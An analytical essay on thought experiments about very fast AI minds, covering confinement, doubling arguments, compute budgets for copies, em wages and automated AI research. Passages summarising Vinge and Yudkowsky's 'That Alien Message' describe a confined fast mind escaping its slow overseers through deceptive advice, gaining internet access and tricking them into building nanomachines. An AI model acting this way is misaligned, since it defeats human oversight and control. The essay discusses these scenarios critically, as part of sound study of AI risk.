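Learning by trial and error also becomes harder. Someone practising throws at a target sees where each ball lands about a second later, while she still remembers how the throw felt. The fast mind would wait more than eleven days, and 100 throws would take it over three years. Computer simulations may not avoid the problem, because speeding up the mind doesn't speed up the other computers it uses. If a simulation takes an hour to run, the mind waits 114 years for the result.

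The following premises therefore conflict for most practical work:

- The mind thinks a million times faster than a human scientist.
- Its instruments, materials and human colleagues work at their usual speed.
- In each subjective year, it achieves what a human scientist achieves in a year.

A project might take a person 99 days of thinking and one day of waiting for an experiment. The fast mind does the thinking in 8.6 seconds but still waits a day for the experiment. It finishes in about a hundredth of the time the person takes, and spends almost all of its subjective time waiting. Pure mathematics benefits most from the extra speed because it requires little besides thought.

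In *What about the Singularity?*, the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers (2006) points out another assumption that may fail. He imagines that his laboratory completes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaves it running until noon on Monday. If it is a million times faster than a person, it has had more than 8,200 subjective years to decide what to do next. Kuipers thinks it would most likely have gone insane from boredom. "Human-level" describes what a mind can do and does not imply that it has human needs. If the AI does have such needs, the story has to include company and occupation at the AI's speed. Kuipers adds that if the AI found ways to amuse and educate itself, and created others like itself to talk to, it could be "somewhere unimaginable to us" by Monday.

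In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the same factor to argue that people could not keep a fast AI locked up. He asks readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years, he says, you could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would incidentally set you free. But five years for the prisoner are less than three minutes for the masters, which is enough time to read a page of advice but hardly enough to act on it. The prisoner would probably have to wait decades or centuries for someone to open the door. Vinge's conclusion can still hold, because the prisoner has all that time to plan, but only if the prisoner can wait that long. Vinge guesses that a mind of this kind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of years for the mind.

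### Hanson's fast emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of brain emulations, which he calls ems. In his scenario, an em that runs faster finds a proportionally smaller physical body most natural to control. A "kilo-em", which runs 1,000 times faster than a person, has a body about a millimetre tall.

This works because speed is distance divided by time. A limb a thousand times shorter, moving at the same speed, completes its swing in a thousandth of the time, so to the kilo-em it seems to move as a human arm does to us. Light likewise crosses three kilometres in a thousandth of the time it needs for 3,000, so three kilometres would seem as far to a kilo-em as the width of a continent seems to us.

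Shrinking the body does not restore everything, because gravity is an acceleration and so involves the square of time. A person 1.7 metres tall falls her own height in about 0.6 seconds. A kilo-em 1.7 millimetres tall falls its own height in 0.019 seconds, which it experiences as 19 seconds, so Hanson says gravity would seem weaker to it. Winds would seem stronger, because their force depends on the body's surface, and a small body has a lot of surface for its weight. At a speed-up of one million, the matching body would be less than two thousandths of a millimetre tall, about the length of a bacterium, and it is hard to see how it could use tools that people would recognise.

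Most of Hanson's ems work in virtual reality, where they can meet comfortably if signals travel back and forth between them faster than they can react. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, reacts in a ten-thousandth. In that time light can travel 15 kilometres and back, so kilo-ems across a large city could meet comfortably. An em a million times faster than a person could meet comfortably only with others within 15 metres.

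People tolerate longer delays on a bad telephone line, and accepting such delays allows larger communities. *Henson On Ems*, a post by Hanson, describes Keith Henson's scenario of spheres in the ocean, each housing about 30 million ems that run a million times faster than people. Henson limits the spheres' size to keep conversational delays within two subjective seconds. Light travels 300 metres in one of the ems' subjective seconds. The post gives 300 metres as the radius, but 30 million cubes with ten-centimetre sides, one for each em, would cover the surface of a sphere 300 metres in diameter. Light could cross that sphere and return in two subjective seconds.

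Hanson also adjusts the ems' careers. He expects the em economy to double every month or faster, so skills would quickly become obsolete by outside time. But an em that ran at least 1,200 times faster than a person could fit a career of a subjective century into one doubling, and its training would stay useful throughout. Ems that often work together would choose the same speed, and those that deal with people would run at close to human speed. A slow em that had to speak to a fast one could move temporarily to faster hardware, which costs more.

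Minds in this economy would have different ideas of what is recent. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that some ems could live entire lives while others were starting a single thought. If starting a thought takes one subjective second and a lifetime is 70 subjective years, their speeds differ by a factor of about two billion.

Hanson's scenario may be wrong about what people or ems would choose. But he asks what a speed-up leaves unchanged, and he openly changes whatever would no longer fit. Readers can therefore dispute one adjustment, such as the reaction time or the rate of economic growth, without rejecting the whole scenario.

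### A very fast dog

Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than extra speed. To show the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight.

A dog whose mind ran a million times faster than normal would experience a thousand years in less than nine hours. If it spent those hours in an ordinary kitchen, almost nothing would happen to it, so it would not be surprising if it failed to learn algebra. The example is fairer if the dog's surroundings speed up too. Hutter's analysis shows that nothing then changes from the dog's point of view. The question is then whether a dog that lived for a thousand years would reach human insight, and most people are confident that it would not.

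Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. For some programs, though, extra time produces better decisions. A chess program that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly if it could finish, but may play badly with only a second per move. Hutter points out that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. With unlimited computation, some would reach the best possible answer on well-defined problems of search and planning, but on problems that involve learning, they usually stop improving before they reach it.

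Vinge's dog shows that making a mind faster does not always make it better. Speed helps when the mind has a method that keeps making progress with more time. A dog has no such method for algebra, but people have one for many subjects, partly because they can write down what they have worked out and build on it. A human mind that ran a million times faster could therefore accomplish far more than the dog example suggests, though there may be ideas that no amount of human thinking would reach.

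### What three frames can reveal

A fast mind could also be very intelligent and still lack information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that such a mind would need much less information than people expect.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star each second. Each star either brightens or dims, so each change carries one *bit* of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half. People have years to analyse the pattern, which turns out to be a picture of a world with five dimensions of space. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the world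 that sent them.

Millennia later, people realise that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock". Humanity is running on an alien computer, and the pictures are frames of a video. People learn how the aliens think, persuade them to provide access to their internet, and trick one into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for humanity and three days for the aliens, so the speed-up factor is about 60 billion, and the ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second outside. The story is meant to show that people would be in the aliens' position if they built a very fast and intelligent AI and tried to keep it confined.

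Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be directly considering the theory, though not necessarily as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky agrees that the available data limit how much anyone can infer. On average, one bit can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits are therefore enough to pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses (2^20 = 1,048,576), and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. He argues that this limit is far above what human scientists achieve. He adds that repeated information counts only once, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

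In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that these qualifications are decisive. A webcam shows that apples accelerate downwards, but it does not show the attraction between masses that Newton's theory of gravity describes. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other, so someone who knew nothing about the Earth would take them as evidence against the theory.

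Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^−12 newtons. In ten seconds that force would move each of them roughly a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times smaller, but the argument works with either.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that there was an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

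More frames of the same scene would not help much, because the first few show that the apple accelerates steadily and later ones mostly repeat this. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, shielded from draughts. Such an experiment isolates one cause from the others, and titotal doubts that a video made for another purpose could provide the same information. titotal also gives readers pictures of an apple and some grass from which they can try to deduce relativity, then reveals that both are computer graphics made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

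The AI must use the bits in an image to work out both the laws of physics and why those laws would produce this particular picture, which involves a camera, a planet and an apple tree. One reply is that the equations of physics fit into less than a kilobyte, so an image has more than enough bits to single them out. But that counts only the bits needed for the laws, and explaining the picture can take many bits even when the laws are short.

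Much of the disagreement depends on what "invent as a hypothesis" means. A mind with enough time could write down general relativity without any data, along with countless other theories. Yudkowsky observes that mathematicians developed the geometry before Einstein needed it. titotal takes the claim to mean that the frames would give the AI good reason to favour the theory, and the criticism seems right on that reading. The theory is of little use to the AI unless it has a reason to choose it over the others.

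The plot of *That Alien Message* depends much less on those three frames than the argument about physics does. Before the people in the story escape, they have watched the aliens for a long time, read their scientific papers and sent orders to their laboratories. They need the aliens to run experiments and do physical work, and they wait millions of years for both. titotal acknowledges that a real AI with internet access would not be short of data like the AI in titotal's argument. But thinking faster would not give it the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

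### Doubling every two subjective years

If fast minds design computers, they might make themselves faster still. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out an early version of this argument. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and equivalent machines, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial scientists. He assumes

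dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, spending adds scientists faster as computing gets cheaper, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster as scientists are added. Solomonoff chose A so that the original community would double x every four years. If the community spends enough to match its own size within a year at the starting price, c becomes infinite in about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending, it takes about eleven years. Solomonoff did not believe c would really become infinite, and wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as one approaches it.

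Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 1996, which Chalmers and Hutter both quote. Computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs do the research, it should double every two *subjective* years. So two years after AIs match human researchers, their speed doubles. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Call the total S:

S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...

The terms after the first add up to half of the whole sum S, so S = 2 + S/2, and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore take place within four years. If the speed rose smoothly instead of in steps, the limit would come sooner, after 2/ln 2 (about 2.9) years.

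The sum is correct, but the step from "two years" to "two subjective years" is doubtful. In the decades when computer speed kept doubling, engineers, factories and test equipment all worked at their normal pace. The record therefore cannot show whether a doubling requires two years of thought, or some thought plus some months of manufacturing that no amount of thought would shorten.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) makes this assumption explicit. Yudkowsky supposes that the engineers, their customers and the rest of the economy all run on the chips the engineers produce, and that robotics supplies sensors and manipulators that speed up as well. If y is subjective time and speed grows as e^y, then dy/dt = e^y, whose solution y = −ln(C − t) becomes infinite at a finite time C. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offers it only to illustrate strong feedback.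 He adds that if sensors and manipulators limit progress, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead. By 2008 the 1996 essay no longer represented his position; Chalmers notes that its web page carried the label "obsolete".

Suppose that each doubling also requires three months of manufacturing, which stay three months however fast the designers think.

| Doubling | Design time | Total without manufacturing | Total with manufacturing |
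|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2.00 years | 2.25 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3.00 years | 3.50 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.50 years | 4.25 years |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 3.88 years | 5.13 years |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 4.00 years | 6.50 years |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4.00 years | 9.00 years |

The argument no longer ends in an infinity. Ten doublings now take about 6.5 years, and because each takes at least three months, there are never more than four a year. To the designers, progress seems to slow almost to a stop. After ten doublings they run 1,024 times faster than at the start, so they wait 256 subjective years for the factory to deliver a chip that they designed in two. From outside, growth is still very fast, since it approaches four doublings a year, which multiply speed by sixteen. Someone who dismissed the original argument because it ended in an infinity would miss this growth.

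A defender could answer that fast designers would improve the factory as well. Even if manufacturing time fell by only 10 per cent with each doubling, all the manufacturing periods together would take 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 years, and there would again be infinitely many doublings, now within 6.5 years. Any minimum manufacturing time above zero, however small, would prevent this. Chemical reactions, moving parts and the speed of light all suggest that there is such a minimum. But the growth rate depends heavily on its size, which the doubling argument doesn't specify.

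### At the four-year mark

Suppose that the laws of physics allowed the original series to run to its end. What would exist four years after the start?

In 1954, the philosopher James Thomson described a lamp with a button that switches it on if it is off, and off if it is on. Someone presses the button to switch the lamp on, presses it again after one minute, again after another half a minute, again after another quarter, and so on. After two minutes she has pressed it infinitely many times. Thomson argued that the lamp can then be neither on nor off, because each time she switched it on she later switched it off, and each time she switched it off she later switched it on again. He concluded that nobody could complete such a series.

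Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that no contradiction follows. The instructions determine the lamp's state at every moment before the two minutes are up, but not at two minutes. Every "off" is followed by an "on", and every "on" by an "off", but all of these happen before the end. The lamp can therefore be either on or off at two minutes without violating the instructions. In the terms used for Norton's infinite rotor, the case is underspecified.

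The series of ever-faster computers has the same gap. It gives the speed at each moment before the four-year mark but describes no machine at that mark. Every generation has a successor, so there is no last one. If the designers alternated between two kinds of chip, nothing in the argument would determine which kind was running after four years, or whether any was. The computer's speed grew beyond every finite value, but to conclude that it must be infinitely fast at four years, we need the further premise that a quantity ends a process at whatever it was approaching. That premise gives no answer for the lamp, which does not approach either state.

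The designers never reach the end of the process. Each doubling takes them two subjective years, so infinitely many doublings take an infinite subjective time, all of it before four years have passed on an outside clock. Physical limits would end the process much earlier, because after 61 doublings the designers would have to design the next computer in less time than light takes to cross a centimetre.

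## Many fast copies drawing on one supply of computing power

The supply of computing power, or *compute*, limits how many fast minds can run long before the speed of light limits how fast each one can run. Stories about advanced AI often specify both the number of copies and their speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects that by about 2027 the machines that trained a model could run millions of instances of it, and that the model could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The same chips can deliver both only if their total compute is at least the number of instances multiplied by the compute each instance needs at that speed.

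### One budget for copies and speed

Let N be the number of copies, s their speed-up factor, c the compute that one copy uses per second of subjective time, and C the supply of compute per second of outside time. Then

N × s × c ≤ C.

Suppose a mind needs 10^15 operations per subjective second, a common rough figure for the human brain. Its owner has a million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2024, each performing about 10^15 operations a second. The number of copies (N) times their speed relative to a human (s) then cannot exceed one million. The owner can run a million copies at human speed, 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, or a single copy at a million times human speed. Each choice gives a million years of thinking in total per calendar year.

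A million copies that each think a million times faster would need a trillion of these chips. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world to have the equivalent of 100 million of them by the end of 2027. An author could close the gap by supposing that the mind needs 10,000 times less compute, but that is an extra assumption, and a mind simplified that far may no longer be a copy of the original.

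### Why faster thinking costs more per thought

So far c has stayed the same at every speed. For language models it rises, as Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, shows with a model of what chips spend their time on when they produce a token:

- *Arithmetic*: about two operations for each parameter.
- *Memory bandwidth*: the chip has to read the parameters from its memory, which can deliver only so many bytes a second.
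- *Network bandwidth*: chips that share the work have to send each other their partial results.
- *Latency*: every message takes some minimum time to arrive, however short it is.

An H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters takes about five thousandths of a second to read the parameters and 16 millionths of a second to do the arithmetic for one user. One reading can serve a whole batch of users, so the chip can handle about 300 of them as quickly as it handles one. Turning some of them away would make each token more expensive without speeding up the rest.

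To go faster, an operator has to spread the model over several chips, so that each has less to read. The chips must then exchange results about four times in every layer of the model. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges per token. In a simplified version of Erdil's model that leaves out network bandwidth, G chips need

0.64 × (√G − 1) + 42.4/G

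milliseconds per token. The first term is latency, which grows with the number of chips, and the second is the time they spend reading memory. (One H100 could not actually hold this model, so the first row below is only for comparison.)

| Chips | Latency | Reading memory | Tokens per second | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 89 | 1.1 |
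| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 234 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 | 15 |

The first increases in speed add little to the cost per token. With 26 chips, the model runs about ten times faster than with one, and each token costs 2.6 times as much. Adding more chips after that makes the model slower as well as more expensive, so this hardware can't run it any faster, whatever the budget.

Network bandwidth makes the trade-off much harsher. Larger batches mean larger messages, so fast service requires smaller batches, and fewer users share each reading. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil's full model gives 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens as a sensible compromise. The maximum speed is 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips serving a single user. At Erdil's price of $2 per chip per hour, this costs about $219 per million tokens, so doubling the speed multiplies the cost by nearly 170.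 An operator who accepted a slightly lower speed could let a few more users share the chips and would pay far less per token.

Engineers can speed up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens for it to check all at once, which can roughly halve the time per token. Smaller models are also faster, since speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, but a model a hundredth of the size is a different mind. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised the speed available at a given cost by about 25 per cent. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase would take about 18 generations.

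The amount of text a copy must keep in memory also changes c, because the chips must reread a condensed form of the earlier text for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what the world's Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run one open model, Kimi K2.6. They could have produced 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest speed Epoch thinks users would accept, the chips could have run 570 million copies with the shorter input or 14 million with the longer.

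These are modelled figures, but engineers can also measure the trade-off directly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the work of coding agents on real hardware and adds agents until the system can no longer meet a target of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. The same machine can serve more agents when the target is slower.

### Work that cannot be divided

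Whether to buy many slow copies or a few fast ones depends on the work. *Amdahl's law*, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how far extra workers can speed up a job. If a fraction f of the job consists of steps that must follow one another, and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish

1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

times sooner than one worker would.

Suppose a job takes one person 100 days, and five of those days are sequential work that can't be split among copies. Fifty copies finish it in 6.9 days. A million copies need just over five days, and no number of copies can finish in less than five. One copy that thinks 20 times faster also needs five days, and one that thinks 50 times faster needs two. A single fast worker can beat an unlimited number of slow ones if the sequential part is thinking. If the sequential part is a five-day experiment, the job takes at least five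 days however many copies there are and however fast they think.

Amdahl's law takes f as given. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* which problems have a large sequential part by nature. In their sudoku example, several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard one, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

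Formally, Liu and colleagues call a problem *parallel* if the number of successive steps needed to solve it grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size, without an explosion in the number of processors. A million numbers can be added in only 20 such steps by adding all the pairs at once, then pairing and adding the sums, and so on. They call all other problems *inherently serial*. Their example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. The row follows only eight simple rules, but nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row much faster than by working through the 999 before it.

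The hypothesis is that for many important tasks, including reasoning, planning and simulating physical systems, progress requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. It assumes that some problems with reasonably fast solutions have no fast parallel ones, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Liu and colleagues also point out that it applies to the hardest cases of a problem. Most cases that come up in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. So the hypothesis gives a reason to expect that f is above zero for much intellectual work, but it doesn't establish whether f is 5 per cent, which gives a limit of 20, or 0.5 per cent, which gives a limit of 200.

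### A million copies at fifty times human speed

Romeo Dean wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the summary, Dean expects that by the end of that year the leading company could use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 500 words a second, or 50 times human speed. The detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second.

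Both versions can be checked against the supply of computing power. In the table, the model has 2 trillion parameters and its copies share the equivalent of a million H100s. At that size, each token takes about 4 × 10^12 operations, and the chips can perform about 2 × 10^21 operations a second on eight-bit numbers.

| | Tokens per second, all copies | Operations per second | Share of the supply |
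|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed table | 260 million | 1.0 × 10^21 | about 50% |
| Summary | 670 million | 2.7 × 10^21 | about 130% |

The figures in the table fit within the supply of computing power, but those in the summary exceed it. Using four-bit numbers, as Dean assumes elsewhere in the forecast, could double the supply. Even then, the chips would have to spend two-thirds of their capacity on useful arithmetic to meet the summary's figures. Epoch AI, in its estimates for OpenAI, assumes that chips running models spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their capacity this way.

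Dean does recognise that running copies faster means running fewer of them. On 1,000 of the specialised chips that Dean expects in 2027, a model with 10 trillion parameters could run as 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or as 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second arrangement is 30 times faster but produces about 15 times fewer tokens, so c rises about fifteenfold. The true increase may be larger, because Dean assumes that the chips lose no time communicating. If each of the model's 250 layers needs four exchanges between chips, as in Erdil's model, 1,350 tokens a second leaves 0.74 millionths of a second per exchange. Erdil allows a millionth of a second for one message between neighbouring H100s, and an exchange takes several messages. Dean's chips would therefore need much faster connections, which Dean assumes without saying how engineers would build them.

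"Fifty times human speed" also depends on the estimate of how fast people think. Dean's figures imply ten words a second, while Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, or just over six a second. The 430 tokens a second in Dean's table are about 320 words, which is 32 times human speed by Dean's estimate and 51 times by Epoch's.

### What counts as one worker

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch started from an estimate that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then considered two estimates of how many tokens make up a day's work. It also discussed an older method, which compares the chips' operations with those of a brain.

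| What counts as one worker | Daily amount | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Eight hours of software tasks, at the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for them | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second all day | 8.6 × 10^19 operations | about 116,000 |

The 7 million figure combines the first two rows. (Epoch says the brain-based figure is about 500 times smaller than its own, but by these numbers it is about 60 times smaller.) The second row seems the most useful because it measures what the model has to do to finish a job someone would pay for. However, it covers only software tasks, and Epoch notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

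Epoch's count of 7 million workers is already a product of number and speed, N × s, so the workers do not correspond to individual copies. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, which 2.2 million sessions could produce at 100 tokens a second each. Adding that each of the 7 million workers thinks many times faster than a person would count the speed twice.

A year later, in an October 2026 report, Epoch AI instead estimated how many frontier-model agents could run at once. Its *Economic impact of AI* puts the number that memory chips shipped through 2027 could support at between 33 and 171 million. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one session that runs without stopping. Because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, they equate these agents with 140 to 700 million employees. They mention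 that agents can work much faster than people, though the quality varies. The conversion does not account for how much an agent gets done in an hour, so multiplying by speed would be legitimate here, though it is not for the 7 million.

The newer figure also covers the whole industry's hardware, while the older one covers only the chips that OpenAI used for running models. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that a fifth of the capacity goes to paying customers. That share could run only 7 to 34 million such agents. All of the hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents if they used the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of a frontier model, which changes only c.

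### The Duplicator

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in *The Duplicator* (2021) what would happen to the economy if a machine could copy people instantly. He borrowed the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. Each copy starts with the original's skills and memories and then leads its own life. Karnofsky concluded that economic growth would accelerate explosively, and thought digital people or sufficiently capable AI could have the same effect.

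His argument starts from a loop that ran through most of history. More people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food and other resources, and the resources supported more people. The loop broke over the past two centuries because families stopped having more children as they grew richer. A duplicator could restore it by letting a richer society use its wealth to make more people.

The economist Michael Kremer had put such a loop into equations in 1993. In a simple version, the growth rate of technology A is proportional to the population L:

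dA/dt = g × A × L

If the population stays fixed at L = 1 and g is 2 per cent a year, technology doubles every 35 years. If the population instead grows in step with technology, so that L = A, the equation becomes dA/dt = g × A². The first doubling then takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third a little over six, and A becomes infinite after 50 years. As with the ever-faster computers, the infinity is a sign that some assumption fails before then.

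Karnofsky drops the assumption that the 20 or so years needed to raise and train a worker keep labour scarce, but he still assumes that each new worker can find food, energy, space and tools. A human body needs about 100 watts of power from food. If today's population doubled every year, then after 18 years people would need more power in food alone than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Karnofsky accepts that growth must eventually end, and argued in another essay that even 2 per cent a year cannot last another ten thousand years. The fixed supply of land and energy therefore limits how long growth could accelerate, but does not refute the claim that it would. Digital copies would meet different limits, because they need electricity and chips instead of farmland.

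A stronger objection is that the equation assumes twice as many people always make technology advance twice as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design the improvements, then install them, then test them. Copies of one person would also tend to share the same blind spots. A duplicator that made a billion copies overnight would therefore not produce a billion people's worth of new ideas by morning, though how much this would slow AI research is a separate question.

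### Wages when workers can be copied

Robin Hanson argued, first in a 1994 essay and later in *The Age of Em*, that copying uploaded minds, or ems, would push wages down to the cost of running one. Suppose that a skilled em earns $40 an hour and that the computer it runs on costs $2 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $38 an hour, so people keep making copies. The extra workers compete for jobs and push the wage down, and copying stays profitable until the wage reaches the cost of running an em. This could happen even if most people refused to be copied, because copies of a few people who are good at their jobs and willing to work for that wage could fill the labour market.

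This is compatible with Karnofsky's growth, because total output can rise while each worker earns less. Suppose output is proportional to L^0.6, where L is the number of workers, land, buildings and machines stay fixed, and wages match what an extra worker adds to output. A thousandfold increase in workers then multiplies output by 63 and cuts the wage to a sixteenth of its previous level. Workers still receive 60 per cent of output, but a thousand times as many people share it. The owners of the land, buildings and machines receive the other 40 per cent, so their income is also multiplied by 63.

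But how far the wage falls depends on which other inputs can multiply too. In the same model, it takes about 1,800 times as many workers to lower the wage from $40 to $2. If buildings and machines multiply along with the workers, and only land, which earns 5 per cent of all income, stays fixed, it takes about 10^26 times as many. Hanson's argument holds only if labour grows faster than the other inputs. Copying a file takes seconds, but each copy needs a computer to run on. Under N × s × c ≤ C, the number of working copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips or the efficiency of the software.

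A second gap in the argument is that competition can make the wage equal to the cost of running a copy either by lowering the wage or by raising the cost. If factories can quickly build more chips, the wage falls from $40 towards $2. If they cannot, employers bid for the existing chips until the rent rises from $2 towards $40, and the chips' owners collect the difference. Epoch AI found some signs of the second outcome in 2026. The world's capacity to run models was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold, which Epoch AI expected to raise the price of the most capable models. Hanson's conclusion seems right for the long run, after the factories have caught up, though that could take decades if energy or materials limit chip production.

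Hanson also assumes that the cost of running an em is nearly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so that c stays constant and a subjective hour costs no more for a fast em than for a slow one. For language models on H100s, that range ends at a few hundred tokens a second. The range may be much wider for emulations, because a brain works in an enormous number of slow, parallel steps. Its cells fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a chip's circuits switch billions of times. If the range is narrower than Hanson thinks, fast ems would need a higher wage for each subjective hour, and employers would hire them only for urgent work.

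The most common objection is that governments would not allow any of this. They could limit copying, or require employers to pay every copy a minimum wage, and employers would then make fewer copies. Hanson assumes, without saying so, that today's rules of property and contract would remain when labour is no longer scarce, and a reader may reasonably assume different rules. He replies that a place that allowed cheap copying would soon outgrow the places that did not. So a wage floor would have to hold almost everywhere, which is possible, but the thought experiment would also have to stipulate it.

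Ordinary people face a harder problem than the ems, because they cannot cut their own running costs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour-long debugging task cost $50 to $100 when a software engineer did it, and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 was able to do it. If copies could do every task at such prices, nobody would pay a person much more. Economists sometimes answer with the principle of *comparative advantage*, which implies that people would still find work as long as compute is scarce, because chips busy with one task are not available for another. But the principle guarantees only that hiring a person is worthwhile at some wage, which could be less than the person needs to live on. Hanson expects people in his scenario to live on investments, which would grow very fast in an economy that doubles every month. Those who had nothing to invest before the change would depend on charity or taxes.

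## Fast automated researchers and the pace of AI progress

An AI company that could run many fast copies of a skilled researcher would probably put them to work on AI research. How much that would speed up progress depends on what else the research needs, especially chips for running experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) addresses this question by comparing three imaginary companies. (An intuition pump is a thought experiment designed to bring out an intuition.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote most of the post, with help from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

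### Three companies with the same compute

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | What a leading company could hire if it expanded rapidly | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

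NormalCorp represents a leading AI company in the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents such a company after AI has taken over its research. The 50 years are subjective time. The real company has 10 million chips for one calendar year, but its AI researchers work 50 times faster than people. To them the year lasts 50 years and the chips seem 50 times slower, so 10 million chips do as much for them as 200,000 would for people working at normal speed. Many stories about fast minds mistakenly speed up the equipment along with the researchers.

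The numbers also roughly fit the limit on copies and speed. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that each fast researcher needs about ten H100s, or 2 million in total, a fifth of the supply. The table lets experiments use that fifth as well, but this makes little difference. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working day and night, plus some gain from better coordination and from leaving easy tasks to weaker models, so the AIs do not have to think 50 times as fast as people.

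The argument first compares NormalCorp with SlowCorp, which has a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody of above-median ability. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with 50 times as much time and 50 times as many researchers, who are also much better. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore infer that AutomatedCorp should progress at least about 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

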